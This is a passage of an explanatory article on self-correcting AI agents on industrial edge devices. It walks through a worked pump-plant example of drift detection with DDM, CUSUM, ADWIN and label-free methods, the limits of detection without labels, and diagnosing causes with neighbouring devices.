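# Self-correcting AI agents on industrial edge devices: detection, joint retraining, coordination and safety

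## Industrial edge agents and the repair loop

An industrial edge agent is a program that observes equipment and chooses and takes actions towards a goal. It runs on an edge device, a computer on or near the equipment, instead of in a distant data centre. The agent usually contains a model trained on past measurements, which turns vibration readings, temperatures or camera images into a judgement such as "bearing worn". These judgements are reliable only while the equipment behaves as it did when engineers collected the training data. Plants replace parts, switch materials and change speeds, so models go out of date. Ordinarily, an engineer notices the problem, gathers new data, trains a new version on another computer and installs it.

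In a self-correcting system, the agents would do most of that work on site. A group of devices would detect that a model had failed, use data from neighbouring devices to look for the cause, retrain the model where it runs and agree on what to do next, without a central system supervising them. Engineers have tested many of the components individually, but most complete systems are still proposals.

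### From the sensor to the cloud

Operational technology (OT) is the hardware and software that monitor and control physical equipment. Engineers commonly draw it as a stack of levels called the Purdue model. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and eight partner agencies, uses these levels to classify the AI now in plants. Sensors and actuators are at the bottom. The next level contains local controllers, chiefly the programmable logic controller (PLC), an industrial computer that runs a machine's fixed control program. The levels above contain the supervisory screens that operators watch, then site-wide systems such as the historian, a database of past measurements, and finally the business network. A gateway is a small industrial computer that collects data from nearby machines and passes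 it up the stack.

What each tier can run depends heavily on its memory. The figures here are rough orders of magnitude, and products vary a good deal.

| Tier | Typical working memory | AI that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor with a microcontroller | A few hundred kilobytes | A very small classifier |
| PLC | Hundreds of kilobytes to tens of megabytes | On some newer models, a light pre-trained classifier |
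| Gateway | About 1 to 16 gigabytes | Several classifiers; at the upper end, a small language model |
| Plant server | Tens to hundreds of gigabytes | Larger language models, joint training, stored history |
| Cloud | No practical limit for one plant | Anything, while the connection lasts |

A classifier with 50,000 parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 50 kilobytes. A language model with four billion parameters needs two gigabytes for its weights alone, even at half a byte each. CISA finds that predictive models are used in the operational levels, while large language models typically stay in the business levels and may work on data exported from the plant. Running an agent built on a language model on a gateway therefore departs from current practice.

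Common reasons for running AI locally are to avoid delay, to keep working when the connection drops and to keep data confidential. Their importance varies from case to case.

*Beyond Scaling* (Tian, Cai and colleagues, 2026), a position paper about personal agents on phones and computers, puts the network overhead of a cloud-based agent at 200 to 500 milliseconds per step and a typical task at 50 to 100 steps, for a total delay of 10 to 50 seconds. A robot arm cannot work with delays like these. But half a second makes little difference to a program that judges the state of a pump once a minute, so delay is a weak reason to run the agent on the device for much condition monitoring.

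Lost connections matter more at industrial sites because some plants are remote and others deliberately cut themselves off. At the Hannover Messe trade fair in 2026, Siemens announced new versions of its edge software and planned to add support for sites with no physical link to outside networks in the second half of the year.

Companies worry about confidential process data leaving the site. CISA adds a security reason to keep it there, because an attacker who obtains a central store of operational data can plan a more precise attack on the equipment. But *Agentic AI in Industry* (Alvanakis Apostolou, Bosch and Holmström Olsson, 2026), an interview study of 16 software practitioners at 12 companies, found that confidentiality rules often pushed firms towards smaller local models that were less capable than large cloud models.

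### Two kinds of agent

The word "agent" covers very different programs. In *Agentic Industrial AI* (2026), a magazine issue from the German applied research institute Fraunhofer IOSB, Philipp Hertweck describes a cycle in which an agent takes in data, plans the necessary steps, acts or proposes an action, then evaluates the result and adjusts its plan. *Toward Edge General Intelligence with Agentic AI and Agentification* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar loop and contrasts it with conventional edge AI, in which a fixed model performs one narrow task. Neither account requires a language model at every step, so simpler programs can also qualify as agents.

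An engineer can combine a small classifier that labels vibration signals with a rule that opens a maintenance request after three successive "bearing worn" readings. Together, the classifier and rule observe, choose and act. The engineer can list every action the system could take, and the same input gives the same output. The system cannot do anything its designers did not foresee, such as read a technician's note about a replaced part.

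An agent built on a language model small enough to run on a gateway or plant server could read the note, query the historian, compare two pumps and draft a plan. It is also harder to test. CISA points out that engineers usually build randomness into the output of large language models, so identical prompts can produce different answers. Tian and colleagues cite a 4-billion-parameter model that matches a 671-billion-parameter one on structured tool use and information seeking, but they concede a substantial gap in open-ended reasoning. They also argue that a small model that makes a series of mistakes lacks the breadth to recover by itself. They propose a separate module in the surrounding software to detect conflicts and drift as a research priority, but they do not report a working one for factories.

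Much of what follows concerns classifiers with rules, because most of the measured results on detection and retraining come from them. Language models appear mainly as candidates for diagnosis and planning.

### Twelve pumps and six steps

In an invented example of the repair loop, a plant has twelve similar pumps. Each pump has a gateway running a vibration classifier that labels the signal "healthy" or "bearing worn". When the label is "bearing worn", a rule on the gateway opens a maintenance request and may send the pump's PLC a request for a lower speed. The PLC accepts only speeds within fixed limits, and a separately engineered safety function can stop the pump regardless of the classifier's output.

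During a routine stop, fitters install a new type of seal on four of the pumps. The seals are sound, but they change how the pumps vibrate, so the four classifiers begin to report worn bearings on healthy machines. The plant has no cloud connection, so the supplier's engineers can't see the data or send a new model. The gateways can still reach one another over the plant's own network.

A complete repair would run in this order:

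1. Detect. A gateway registers that its classifier has become unreliable. The usual culprit is drift: a change over time in the data a model receives, or in the relation between those data and the right answer.
2. Diagnose. The group works out what changed. New seals, loose sensors and failing bearings may look alike from one gateway. Eight unchanged pumps and a maintenance log help to tell them apart.
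3. Retrain. The four gateways adjust their classifiers' parameters with fresh vibration data. For this they need labels, meaning correct answers for individual data points, and a trustworthy label usually comes from a technician who has inspected the pump.
4. Check. Each gateway tests the new version on recordings that played no part in its training, among them old recordings of bearings that really were worn, and compares the result with the version in service.
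5. Act. The gateway installs the new version, keeps the present one, returns to an earlier approved version (a rollback) or calls a technician.
6. Record. The group stores what changed, on what evidence and with whose approval, a trail that regulators may also demand.

The order matters. Suppose one of the four pumps has both a new seal and a failing bearing. If its gateway retrained before anyone had determined the cause, the classifier would learn to treat the sound of a failing bearing as normal. The alarm would stop and every measure of agreement between model and data would improve, while the bearing kept wearing out. A thorough check might catch the mistake, but only if the plant had kept suitable recordings of real faults.

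### Four degrees of central control

The same repair loop can be managed from different places. In a cloud-managed system, the devices collect data and run models, while a remote service decides when to retrain and sends out new versions. During the outage at the pump plant, such a system cannot retrain or update its models, so the false alarms continue. A plant-managed system moves the remote service's functions to a server on site, so the loop keeps running without the cloud but stops if that server fails.

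The devices can also elect a coordinator. One of the twelve gateways then merges the models and settles disputes, and if it fails, the remaining eleven elect another. Elections need voting rules, including a quorum, which is the number of devices that must agree before the group may act. In a fully peer-to-peer system, no device has a special role. Each gateway exchanges models with a few neighbours and averages them, a method known as gossip learning. No single machine's failure can then stop the repair, but engineers also have no single place to see which version runs on which pump or to halt a bad update before it spreads.

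Many systems that their designers call decentralised keep a central learner. The word often describes where the data stay rather than where the learning happens. In federated learning, devices train on their own data and share only model updates, but a server usually collects and merges them. Tian and colleagues, for instance, class federated aggregation as "decentralized learning". A practical test is whether there is a single machine whose loss of power would end all further learning; if there is, the system has a centre.

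### Earlier self-managing systems

The goal of building self-correcting systems long predates language models. In 2001 IBM began to promote autonomic computing, the idea that computer systems should manage themselves because they were becoming too complex for their administrators. Jeffrey Kephart and David Chess of IBM gave the idea its standard form in *The Vision of Autonomic Computing* (2003), in which a manager program monitors a system, analyses the measurements, plans a change and executes it, drawing on shared knowledge at each step. The six steps above descend from that loop. IBM's manager repaired a separate system, such as a server or a database, but at the pump plant the broken part is the classifier that does the monitoring. The gateways therefore need some independent evidence that it has failed.

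From the 1990s, researchers assigned software agents to factory machines and orders and let them negotiate over which machine would do which job. The approach never became standard practice. Thomas Usländer, whose essay opens Fraunhofer IOSB's issue, blames immature networks and business software, and AI that was "mostly symbolic, brittle and slow". The agent systems weren't capable enough to justify their complexity, and simpler web applications were sufficient.

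He thinks the prospects are better now, for two reasons. Language models can interpret loosely worded instructions, or "at least seem to". Two decades of standardisation, such as the OPC UA protocol for exchanging machine data, have also made it cheaper to connect an agent to real equipment. But he thinks language models have not solved the problem of agreeing on meaning. Two agents may still use one word for different quantities, which is serious if one reads "speed" as a motor's rotation and the other as the flow in a pipe.

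### What companies deploy in 2026

Schneider Electric (2026) made the year's most direct commercial claim on 22 October, when it announced "Industrial AI Agents at the Edge" with the chip designer NVIDIA and the server maker HPE. The agents run on HPE servers at the customer's site, which puts them in the plant-server tier, well above the gateway. There are three kinds, for control-system monitoring, cybersecurity and energy saving. Each is meant to identify a problem, assess its likely effects, recommend or initiate a response and then verify that the response worked.

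That covers a large part of the repair loop, but the loop is applied to the plant. Schneider Electric does not claim that the agents detect and retrain their own failing models. The phrase "recommends or initiates" also does not specify which actions go ahead without approval, which is the question that matters most to an operator.

The evidence from customers is weaker than the announcement's opening suggests. Schneider Electric writes that practical application "can already be seen" at CMPC Chile, a pulp and paper producer, but the agents are a "future introduction" there. For three years, CMPC has run an older monitoring product that shows specialists the health of control systems, servers and network switches. CMPC's manager expects people to stay in control of critical decisions.

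Siemens's Industrial AI Suite comes closer to the retraining half of the loop. The suite, which Siemens made generally available at the Hannover Messe, lets customers retrain models with a combination of images and production data. According to Automation World's *Siemens Expands Automation Portfolio Toward AI-Powered, Autonomous Production*, customers can retrain, validate and redeploy models on their own premises. Siemens calls this a closed loop, meaning that data from a model's operation are used to improve later versions of it. Siemens does not claim that the software detects model failures on its own or approves replacements without an engineer.

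Siemens uses more than 100 AI algorithms at its electronics factory in Erlangen. When new orders arrive, an agent generates several production plans and shows planners the consequences of each. A digital twin (a simulation of the whole factory) tests the plans before anyone carries them out. The company says this can cut costs by up to 20 percent, but no outside source has confirmed this figure. In November, Siemens extended another agent to process plants, where it explains and checks control logic and drafts new modules for engineers.

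Work on smaller hardware has so far been limited to demonstrations. Qualcomm's *From natural language to robot execution* describes an agent that controls a robot arm from spoken commands, running on an Arduino UNO Q, a computer board about the size of a credit card. A phone transcribes the speech, and Qualcomm says the board recognises the parts in the camera image within 20 milliseconds without using the cloud. This is decent evidence that a cheap board can run the acting part of an agent, but it doesn't show whether the board could repair its own model.

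Across these products, staff generally decide which plan to adopt, which rules an agent follows and whether a critical action goes ahead. In an October analysis, TechTarget says industrial agents are more about coordination than control, and argues that even an agent that supervises other agents needs a human supervisor. The agencies behind the 2025 guidance take a similar position. SC Media's *CISA issues joint guidance on secure use of AI in OT systems* reports that the closing part of the guidance emphasizes failsafe mechanisms and human involvement in decisions.

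None of these companies reports a plant that runs all six steps unsupervised. Vendors' announcements don't cover every factory, and a firm might keep such a system quiet, though vendors have good reason to advertise one. Alvanakis Apostolou and colleagues found similarly limited autonomy in a neighbouring field when they interviewed people about software development in industrial companies. They graded practice on a scale from 0 to 5, where level 5 means that agents monitor, repair and regenerate software by themselves. Seven companies had reached level 1 in production, four level 2 and one level 3. None reported level 4 or 5, even though the recruitment favoured people who already knew AI well.

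They explain that several companies had capable experimental agents but could not put them into production, because tests caught particular faults without establishing that a result was right for its purpose. A person had to judge that, and the judging became harder as the agents produced more. This is the check, the fourth step in the repair loop. At the pump plant, it would fall to someone who can tell whether a bearing is healthy when the classifier raises no alarm.

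## Detecting that a model has failed

The repair loop starts with evidence that a classifier has become unreliable. A single output cannot provide this evidence, because the classifier returns "healthy" or "bearing worn" for any vibration reading, even one unlike anything in its training data. The evidence has to come from inspections, the stream of readings or the pattern of outputs over time, and how much it can reveal depends on what has changed at the pump.

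### Changes in the readings and changes in their meaning

Let x be the input, here a vibration reading, and y the correct answer. P(x) is the distribution of inputs, or how often each kind of reading occurs. P(y|x), the probability of y given x, is the relation between inputs and answers, such as the share of pumps with a certain reading that have a worn bearing. Their product is the full distribution of readings and answers, P(x, y) = P(x) P(y|x), so a change in either factor is drift.

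MOA's *Dealing with Change*, a chapter on software for learning from data streams, calls a change in P(x) alone "virtual" and any change in P(y|x) "real". The survey *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023) notes that other writers call virtual changes "data drift" and real changes "concept drift".

Either can happen without the other. Suppose the plant runs its pumps at full speed more often in winter, so the gateways record more full-speed readings. P(x) changes, but a reading that indicated a worn bearing in summer still does. The classifier keeps working if its training data covered full speed well, but it may make more mistakes if the data contained only a handful of full-speed readings, even though the relation it was meant to learn hasn't changed.

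Now suppose fitters put a cheaper type of bearing into a healthy pump, and the new type wears out without the old type's rattle. The readings look the same before the swap, just after it, and a year later when the new bearing is worn. P(x) has therefore not changed, but P(y|x) has, because a smooth reading no longer rules out wear. The classifier wrongly continues to report "healthy" after the bearing has worn out.

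The new seals in the earlier example change both, because they shift the readings and make healthy pumps produce readings that used to come from worn bearings. *Label-Free Concept Drift Assessment for Reliable AI in Emerging Wireless Applications* (Tziouvaras, Fortuna and colleagues, 2025) calls this combination dataset shift. It also lists prior-probability shift, in which some answers become more or less common but each fault still produces the same readings. An example would be a bad batch of grease that wore out many bearings at once.

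### Counting mistakes

If technicians inspect the pumps, the gateway can simply count how often its classifier was wrong. In 2004 Gama, Medas and colleagues, in *Learning with Drift Detection*, turned this idea into the Drift Detection Method (DDM), which works as follows:

1. After each inspection, update the error rate p, the share of wrong answers among the n answers checked so far.
2. Calculate its standard deviation, s = √(p(1 − p)/n), which measures how far chance alone tends to move the error rate.
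3. Whenever p + s reaches a new low, store the two values as p_min and s_min.
4. If p + s climbs to p_min + 2 s_min, issue a warning and begin to store new examples.
5. If it climbs to p_min + 3 s_min, declare drift and train a new model on the examples stored since the warning. If the error rate falls back before then, treat the warning as a false alarm.

For example, a model that has made 10 mistakes in 200 inspections has an error rate p of 5 percent, with a standard deviation s of about 1.5 points. DDM signals drift when p + s passes 9.6 percent. If new seals then raise the true error rate to 30 percent and the mistakes arrive evenly, DDM gives a warning after 12 more inspections and signals drift after 26, nearly four weeks at one inspection a day.

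A longer record makes DDM slower to detect a change. With 2,000 past inspections at the same 5 percent, it would need about 79 more inspections to declare one. According to MOA, this is DDM's main drawback, because p averages over every example since the last change and a long run of good results dilutes the recent bad ones. The test stores only four numbers (the two minima, the count of inspections and the count of mistakes). The examples it keeps after a warning take more room, especially when the change is slow.

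Gama and colleagues tested DDM on eight artificial datasets. In one, called SINE1, the examples are points spread evenly over a square, and the correct answer for each depends on whether it lies below a curve. After 1,000 examples, they reversed all the answers. A neural network that kept learning from old and new examples together ended with an error rate of 49 percent, while the same network with DDM ended at 2 percent. For the perceptron, a simpler learner, DDM reduced the error rate only from 12.6 to 11.5 percent. DDM never declared a change on census data from a single point in time, where nothing should have drifted.

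These tests supplied the correct answer, or label, immediately after each prediction. A plant that inspects once a day gets a label for only one minute in 1,440, so most detectors for industrial use rely on data that is easier to obtain.

### Watching a stream of numbers

A gateway can track many values without a technician, such as vibration strength in a frequency band or the classifier's confidence in its answer. The CUSUM (cumulative sum) test, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954, raises an alarm when the mean of one of these values shifts.

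The gateway first measures the mean and standard deviation of the number during a period when the pump is sound. It then expresses each new value as z, the distance from that mean in standard deviations, and keeps one running score:

new score = max(0, old score + z − k)

The allowance k absorbs ordinary fluctuation, so the score tends to climb only when values stay high. The test raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold h. This version detects increases, and a mirror-image version detects decreases. MOA's rule of thumb is to set k to half the change worth detecting, in standard deviations, and its typical values for h are 3 to 5.

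Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but delays detection. The figures below come from a standard approximation that assumes independent, normally distributed readings, k = 0.5, one reading a minute and a true shift of one standard deviation.

| Threshold h | Average delay after the shift | Average time between false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 minutes | 5.6 hours |
| 5 | 10 minutes | 16 hours |
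| 8 | 16 minutes | 13 days |

Bearings usually wear over weeks, so the extra eight minutes hardly matter and a high threshold is the obvious choice. A detector for fast failures has less room to raise its threshold. Detectors will also perform worse on real readings than the table shows, because real readings are rarely independent. MOA notes that a fault in one component often sets off a burst of faults in related ones, and a warm afternoon shifts many successive readings in the same direction.

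The Page-Hinkley test is a close variant. It compares each value with the running mean of the stream, so it needs no baseline measured beforehand. It subtracts an allowance from each deviation, adds up the results, and raises an alarm when the total is far enough above its lowest point so far. A very slow drift can shift the running mean too, so the test may miss it. Both tests store only a few numbers and need only a few arithmetic operations per reading.

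Engineers who use these tests must decide in advance how large a change matters, and with a fixed window of recent data they must also guess how quickly changes happen. *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing* (Bifet and Gavaldà, 2007) introduced ADWIN, a detector that avoids the guess about speed by adjusting the length of its window. ADWIN tries many ways of splitting the window into an older and a newer part and compares their averages. If the two averages differ by more than chance would explain, it discards the older part and reports a change. Otherwise the window keeps growing.

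For values between 0 and 1, the simplest version of ADWIN allows a difference of up to

ε = √( ln(4n/δ) / 2m ), with m = 1/(1/n₀ + 1/n₁)

where n₀ and n₁ are the numbers of values in the two parts, n is their total and δ is a false-alarm setting. With δ at 0.002 and a window of 1,000 confidence scores cut in the middle, the average must move by about 0.17 before ADWIN reacts. With 10,000 scores, a move of 0.06 is enough. A quiet history thus makes ADWIN more sensitive to small changes, while it makes DDM slower. Bifet and Gavaldà also proved bounds on the rates of false alarms and missed changes. The bound behind this formula is cautious, though, and MOA warns that tests built on it raise few false alarms but take longer to detect a change.

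ADWIN stores summaries of blocks of readings instead of every value. The blocks double in length with age, so a window of a million readings needs about a hundred summaries, which take up one or two kilobytes. Benmachiche, Rais and Slimi (2025), in *Real-Time Machine Learning for Embedded Anomaly Detection*, report that simple statistical methods generally need less than 10 kilobytes, which is small enough for a sensor's microcontroller. An edge device therefore has enough memory to run such a test beside each classifier.

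### Twelve gateways, one test a minute

A low false-alarm rate per test can still produce frequent false alarms across a group of gateways. Suppose each of the twelve gateways runs a test every minute, and each test has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a false alarm. The group runs 12 × 1,440 = 17,280 tests a day, which produce an average of 17,280 ÷ 10,000, or about 1.7, false alarms. If the tests are independent, at least one false alarm occurs on 82 percent of days.

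Real failures are much rarer. If equipment changes at the plant broke the classifiers twice a year, technicians would see about 630 false alarms for every two real ones and would soon stop checking them. A system that retrained on every alarm would be even worse, because it would change working models more than once a day for no reason.

To bring the group down to one false alarm a month, the engineers could lower the chance of a false alarm per test to about 1 in 520,000. They could also keep the chance at 1 in 10,000 and test once an hour, which gives one false alarm in 35 days but delays detection by up to an hour. Requiring three alarms in a row helps less than it would if the tests were independent, because successive tests share most of their data, and whatever caused the first false alarm will often cause the next two. Three independent tests would all give false alarms only once in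 a trillion times.

### Detection without labels

The simplest signal for a label-free detector to monitor is the model's confidence. A classifier usually gives each possible answer a score, and the gateway can use CUSUM or ADWIN to detect a fall in the highest score. This works when unfamiliar readings land near the border between "healthy" and "bearing worn", where the highest score is low. But the new seals might push readings far onto the "bearing worn" side of the border. The classifier would then be wrong but more confident than before, so the detector would miss the error.

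Reconstruction error is measured without the classifier. It comes from an autoencoder, a small neural network that compresses a reading and then rebuilds it. An autoencoder trained on healthy pumps rebuilds familiar readings well and unfamiliar ones badly, so a rise in its error indicates something new. Benmachiche and colleagues cite a version that monitors industrial equipment on an Arduino-class board, so the method can run on cheap hardware. But the error shows only that something is unfamiliar, so the diagnosis step has to find the cause.

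Distribution tests compare a batch of recent readings with a stored reference batch. For a single measurement, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test compares the share of readings at or below each value in the two batches and uses the largest gap. With 1,000 readings in each batch, a gap of about 6 percentage points is significant at the usual 5 percent level. To test many measurements together, engineers can train a second classifier to distinguish recent readings from reference readings. If it does no better than chance, it has found no difference between the batches.

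Such tests react to harmless changes as well as harmful ones. With 100,000 readings per batch, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test flags a gap as small as 0.6 points, which a slightly warmer week could produce. *Request-and-Reverify* (2018) names false positives as the major drawback of label-free detectors, because noise and real change are hard to tell apart. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026), which concerns fraud and similar risk decisions, notes that a change in P(x) may have no effect on a model's performance. The winter speeds at the pump plant are an example of such a change.

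Tziouvaras and colleagues tried to link the alarm more closely to the decision to retrain. They proposed two detectors, each of which trains its own small model on the original labelled data as a baseline.

The first, Confidence-Filtered Pseudo-Label Transfer (CFPT), uses the deployed model to label a new batch and keeps only the labels given with at least 90 percent confidence. These pseudo-labels stand in for correct labels. CFPT trains its yardstick model for five rounds on the original data, copies it and trains the copy for five rounds on the pseudo-labelled data. Each round yields an F1 score, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines the share of answers that are right with the share of cases found. If the two series of scores differ by more than 0.5 on average, CFPT flags the deployed model for retraining.

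The second detector, TabAutoDrift, trains part of a neural network to represent the new, unlabelled readings without using pseudo-labels. It then trains the whole network to classify the original data. If the learned representation makes this classification much harder or easier to learn, the new readings and the original data probably come from different distributions.

The data came from wireless networks, not factories. The first dataset contains Bluetooth signal strengths from 25 outdoor positions. The deployed model, a random forest, was trained to identify ten of them. The researchers then gave it 30 more batches, and in every third batch, between 10 and 55 percent of the readings came from positions that were not in the training data. The second dataset contains signal traces from wireless links with four kinds of fault. Five of its eight test batches included kinds of trace that were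 not in the training data.

| Detector | Bluetooth: drifts caught (of 10) | Bluetooth: false alarms (of 20) | Links: drifts caught (of 5) | Links: false alarms (of 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabAutoDrift | 9 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| CFPT | 8 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| DDM, fed with confidence | 7 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| CUSUM | 7 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Page-Hinkley | 6 | 8 | 4 | 1 |
| ADWIN | 6 | 4 | 2 | 2 |

On the Bluetooth data, the new detectors are clearly better at avoiding false alarms. The link data provide much weaker evidence, since they include only three undrifted batches and TabAutoDrift only ties with CUSUM and Page-Hinkley. The record of no false alarms on the Bluetooth data also covers only 20 batches. A detector with a true false-alarm rate of 13 percent per batch would raise no false alarms in 20 batches about once in sixteen attempts. The researchers ran their detectors 200 times, but always on the same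 batches, so the repeats measure randomness in training and don't test new conditions.

DDM was also at a disadvantage, because Tziouvaras and colleagues assumed that no labels were available and replaced real errors with the random forest's lack of confidence. Its row in the table therefore shows how well a classifier's confidence reveals drift. It did so moderately well, with seven of ten drifts caught and three false alarms.

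Applying these results to the pumps raises several problems. All the drift in the tests came from new classes, which at the plant would correspond to faults the classifier had never seen, such as air in the pump. A new seal on a healthy pump would cause a different kind of drift, and Tziouvaras and colleagues list other kinds among the tests still to do. Their detectors took 9 to 19 seconds per batch on a computer with a graphics processor, compared with at most about 5 seconds for the older methods. That is quick enough for slow drift, though a gateway would probably need longer. A pump gateway taking one reading a minute would also need 11 days to collect the 16,290 readings in a Bluetooth batch.

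Benmachiche and colleagues found the same gap across the wider literature on small devices. Researchers seldom use methods that can adapt to drift on the device itself. Most assume that normal behaviour stays fixed or rely on the cloud for retraining.

### The failures that unlabelled data cannot reveal

No improvement to a label-free detector will let it catch every failure, because it calculates its alarm from the readings. It may also use the classifier's answers, its confidence scores or an autoencoder's error, but the gateway calculates all of those from the readings too. If P(y|x) changes while the readings keep exactly the same distribution, including their order in time, then everything the detector calculates also keeps the same distribution. Its chance of raising an alarm after the change is therefore still its false-alarm rate. A detector with a 1 in 10,000 chance of a false alarm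 per test has the same 1 in 10,000 chance per test of raising an alarm after the model fails in this way.

SINE1 is an extreme case because its points cover the square evenly both before and after the reversal. A classifier that was right about every point becomes wrong about every point, while its inputs and confidence scores look the same as before. The bearing that wears out without a rattle is a milder case. *Time to Retrain?* (2024) and *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* both state this limit, and the latter notes that fraudsters exploit it by making stolen-card payments resemble legitimate ones.

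Label-free detection therefore always relies on an assumption about how conditions change. According to *Time to Retrain?*, the usual assumption is that P(x) and P(y|x) tend to change together. This is often reasonable in a plant, since new parts and materials usually alter both the vibration and what it indicates about the machine. If engineers can assume that each fault still looks the same and only how often it occurs has changed, they can estimate the new rates from the classifier's outputs. Engineers cannot confirm either assumption from the unlabelled readings alone.

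Adding a second kind of measurement to x can also help. For example, a bearing that wears without rattling may still run hot, which a temperature sensor would register. Other faults may still go undetected because they change neither vibration nor temperature.

The remaining remedy is to inspect some pumps even when nothing seems wrong. If the classifiers on four of the twelve pumps have failed and a technician inspects six pumps at random, the chance of including at least one of the four is 97 percent. If only one classifier has failed, the chance of finding it is 50 percent. Random inspection is therefore likely to find a failure that affects many machines, but the plant has to inspect every pump to be sure of finding one that affects a single machine.

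Some methods try to get more information from each inspection. *Request-and-Reverify* uses a first test to flag a possible problem and a second to check it, requesting labels only when they are needed. CDSeer, the detector in *Time to Retrain?*, labels a subset of the data and aims to find changes in P(y|x) even when the inputs stay the same. The same paper criticises earlier methods for using a particular metric to choose which points to label, which makes them fragile when the data or the model changes. For example, if a plant inspected only the pumps for which its classifier had low confidence, it would never check the quietly worn bearing, which the classifier labels with high confidence, so at least some inspections have to be random.

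### Asking a language model how sure it is

An agent built on a language model can state its confidence in words, for example by reporting that it is 90 percent sure the new seals explain the alarms. It may be a mistake to let the agent retrain a classifier whenever this figure is high and call a technician whenever it is low.

A model's stated confidence is useful only if it is calibrated, meaning that it matches how often the model is right. About nine in ten of the diagnoses it gives at 90 percent confidence should be correct. If technicians check 200 of these and find 140 correct, the accuracy is 70 percent and the model is overconfident by 20 points. Calibration can only be measured with checked answers, so labels are still needed. The result may no longer hold if the model, the questions or the plant changes.

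Even if a model is perfectly calibrated, its confidence figures might not identify which diagnoses are wrong. A model that reported 70 percent confidence in every diagnosis and was right 70 percent of the time would be perfectly calibrated, but its confidence would be the same for right and wrong diagnoses. The proof above also applies to stated confidence, because the agent calculates it from its inputs. If a new bearing wears without changing any of those inputs, the agent's confidence will not change either.

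Because a language model's output is partly random, it may report 90 percent confidence on one attempt and 75 percent on the next when asked the same question. Asking several times and comparing the answers reduces this noise, but it measures consistency rather than accuracy. A model that misreads the maintenance log the same way five times will give five matching answers. Technicians can reasonably use the agent's confidence to decide which pump to visit first, provided they also visit some pumps for which the agent reports no uncertainty.

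## Finding the cause with help from neighbouring devices

A drift alarm at one of the pumps with new seals shows when the vibration changed and by how much, but a loose sensor, a worn bearing, the new seal or a network fault could have caused the change. Retraining is the right response to only some of these causes.

### Four causes and their responses

| Cause | Example at a pump | Right response | Retrain? |
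|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty sensor | The vibration sensor has worked loose | Ignore its readings and repair or replace it | No, unless the new sensor measures differently |
| Failing machine | A bearing is wearing out | Slow or stop the pump and repair it | No, though recordings of the fault can help train a later version |
| Legitimate process change | Fitters have installed a new type of seal | Confirm that the pump is sound, then update the classifier | Yes, if the classifier now makes mistakes |
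| Software or network fault | A gateway keeps resending the same minute of data | Repair the software or connection and discard the bad data | No |

Retraining the classifier on readings from a loose sensor would fit it to the sensor's error, and the classifier would be wrong again as soon as a technician tightened the sensor. Retraining on readings from a failing bearing is worse, because it can suppress a correct alarm.

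### The limits of a single sensor

Some faults leave a recognisable pattern. A value that stays frozen while the pump speeds up suggests a stuck sensor, and an exact repeat of earlier readings suggests a software fault. *Distinguishing Process Change, Instrument Fault and Data-Path Corruption in Streaming Telemetry* (Klymenko, 2026) combines such signs with CUSUM, ADWIN and other simple tests in a fixed set of rules that assign each alarm to the process, the sensor or the data path, or leave it undetermined. Most of the method's memory is a block of about 10 kilobytes per sensor, so a gateway could easily run it.

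Other faults leave no such pattern. Suppose each reading y is the true value x plus the sensor's bias b and some random noise n:

y = x + b + n

The sensor's reading y rises by an amount a whether the true value or the sensor's bias rises by a. The two cases produce identical distributions of readings, so no test on those readings alone can separate them. Knowing how fast the process can change sometimes helps. If a tank's level can rise by at most one centimetre a minute, a jump of ten centimetres in the last minute must come from the sensor or the data path. But a slow sensor drift stays within that limit and looks exactly like a real trend.

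Klymenko tested the rules on simulated readings from a tank and a heated vessel, with 2,942 artificial faults and process changes. The method detected 96.3 percent of these events and identified the right cause for 91.2 percent of those it detected. But it attributed only 2 of 207 detected sensor drifts to the sensor. When a second sensor measured how fast the true value was changing, the method attributed 198 of 213 detected drifts to the sensor and identified the right cause for 99.0 percent of all detected events.

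That second sensor was very accurate and immune to the first one's faults, which is a generous assumption. On recorded signals from a real water-circulation rig, with artificial faults added and no second sensor, the method detected 80.8 percent of events and identified the cause of 84.5 percent of those correctly. False alarms rose from about 0.2 to 3.6 an hour. Klymenko, who designed both the method and the benchmark, concludes that the method raises too many alarms on real data to run unattended.

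A second sensor also cannot distinguish a failing machine from a legitimate change, because both really alter the vibration. Wojak-Strzelecka, Bobek and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Differentiating Between Failures and Domain Shifts in Industrial Data Streams*, studied this problem with simulated data for a steel-rolling mill. They trained four standard anomaly detectors on data for the mill's main product, and all four flagged new products as well as a bearing failure.

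Their own method adapts a model to each new stretch of data and shows an expert which measurements the adapted model relies on. During the bearing failure, the influence of motor current and torque at the damaged rolling stand changed sharply. An automatic test for such changes found this one but also flagged two at healthy stands, which were probably false alarms. The data contained only one failure. The method leaves the final decision to a person who also knows about recent repairs.

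### The incident card

Neighbouring devices can supply some of the missing evidence. Xue, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Troubleshooter That Never Sleeps*, describe how agents might organise this, using a road sensor that reports how much of the time vehicles occupy a lane. The sensor sticks at one value, and the agents respond as follows:

1. The sensor's local agent finds that the value barely varies. It lists the programs that use the readings and predicts which of them will go wrong.
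2. It sends the other agents an incident card, a short message that gives the symptoms, the time window and its confidence.
3. An agent at the roadside compares the readings with nearby sensors and cameras. Another agent, in the cloud, looks for the same pattern at other sites and checks whether recent model updates used the bad readings.
4. The roadside agent quarantines the stream, so that other programs stop using it, and substitutes an estimate from adjacent sensors. The cloud agent keeps the affected interval out of training.

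The article proposes this design but reports no experiments testing it. The design relies on the cloud for part of the work. At the pump plant, a plant server or one of the gateways would have to do that part.

The card is small enough for a slow plant network. "Pump 7, vibration frozen since 14:05, confidence 90 percent" is less than 100 bytes, while one minute of raw vibration data, sampled 10,000 times a second at two bytes a sample, is 1.2 megabytes. Quarantine is also easy to reverse if the gateway keeps the raw readings.

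The substitute estimate is harder to apply to pumps because eleven healthy pumps cannot show whether the twelfth has a worn bearing, whereas traffic in one lane is a good guide to traffic in the next. If the group quarantines pump 7's only vibration sensor, nobody is monitoring that pump's bearing until a technician repairs the sensor or inspects the pump.

### Checks against physics and sister machines

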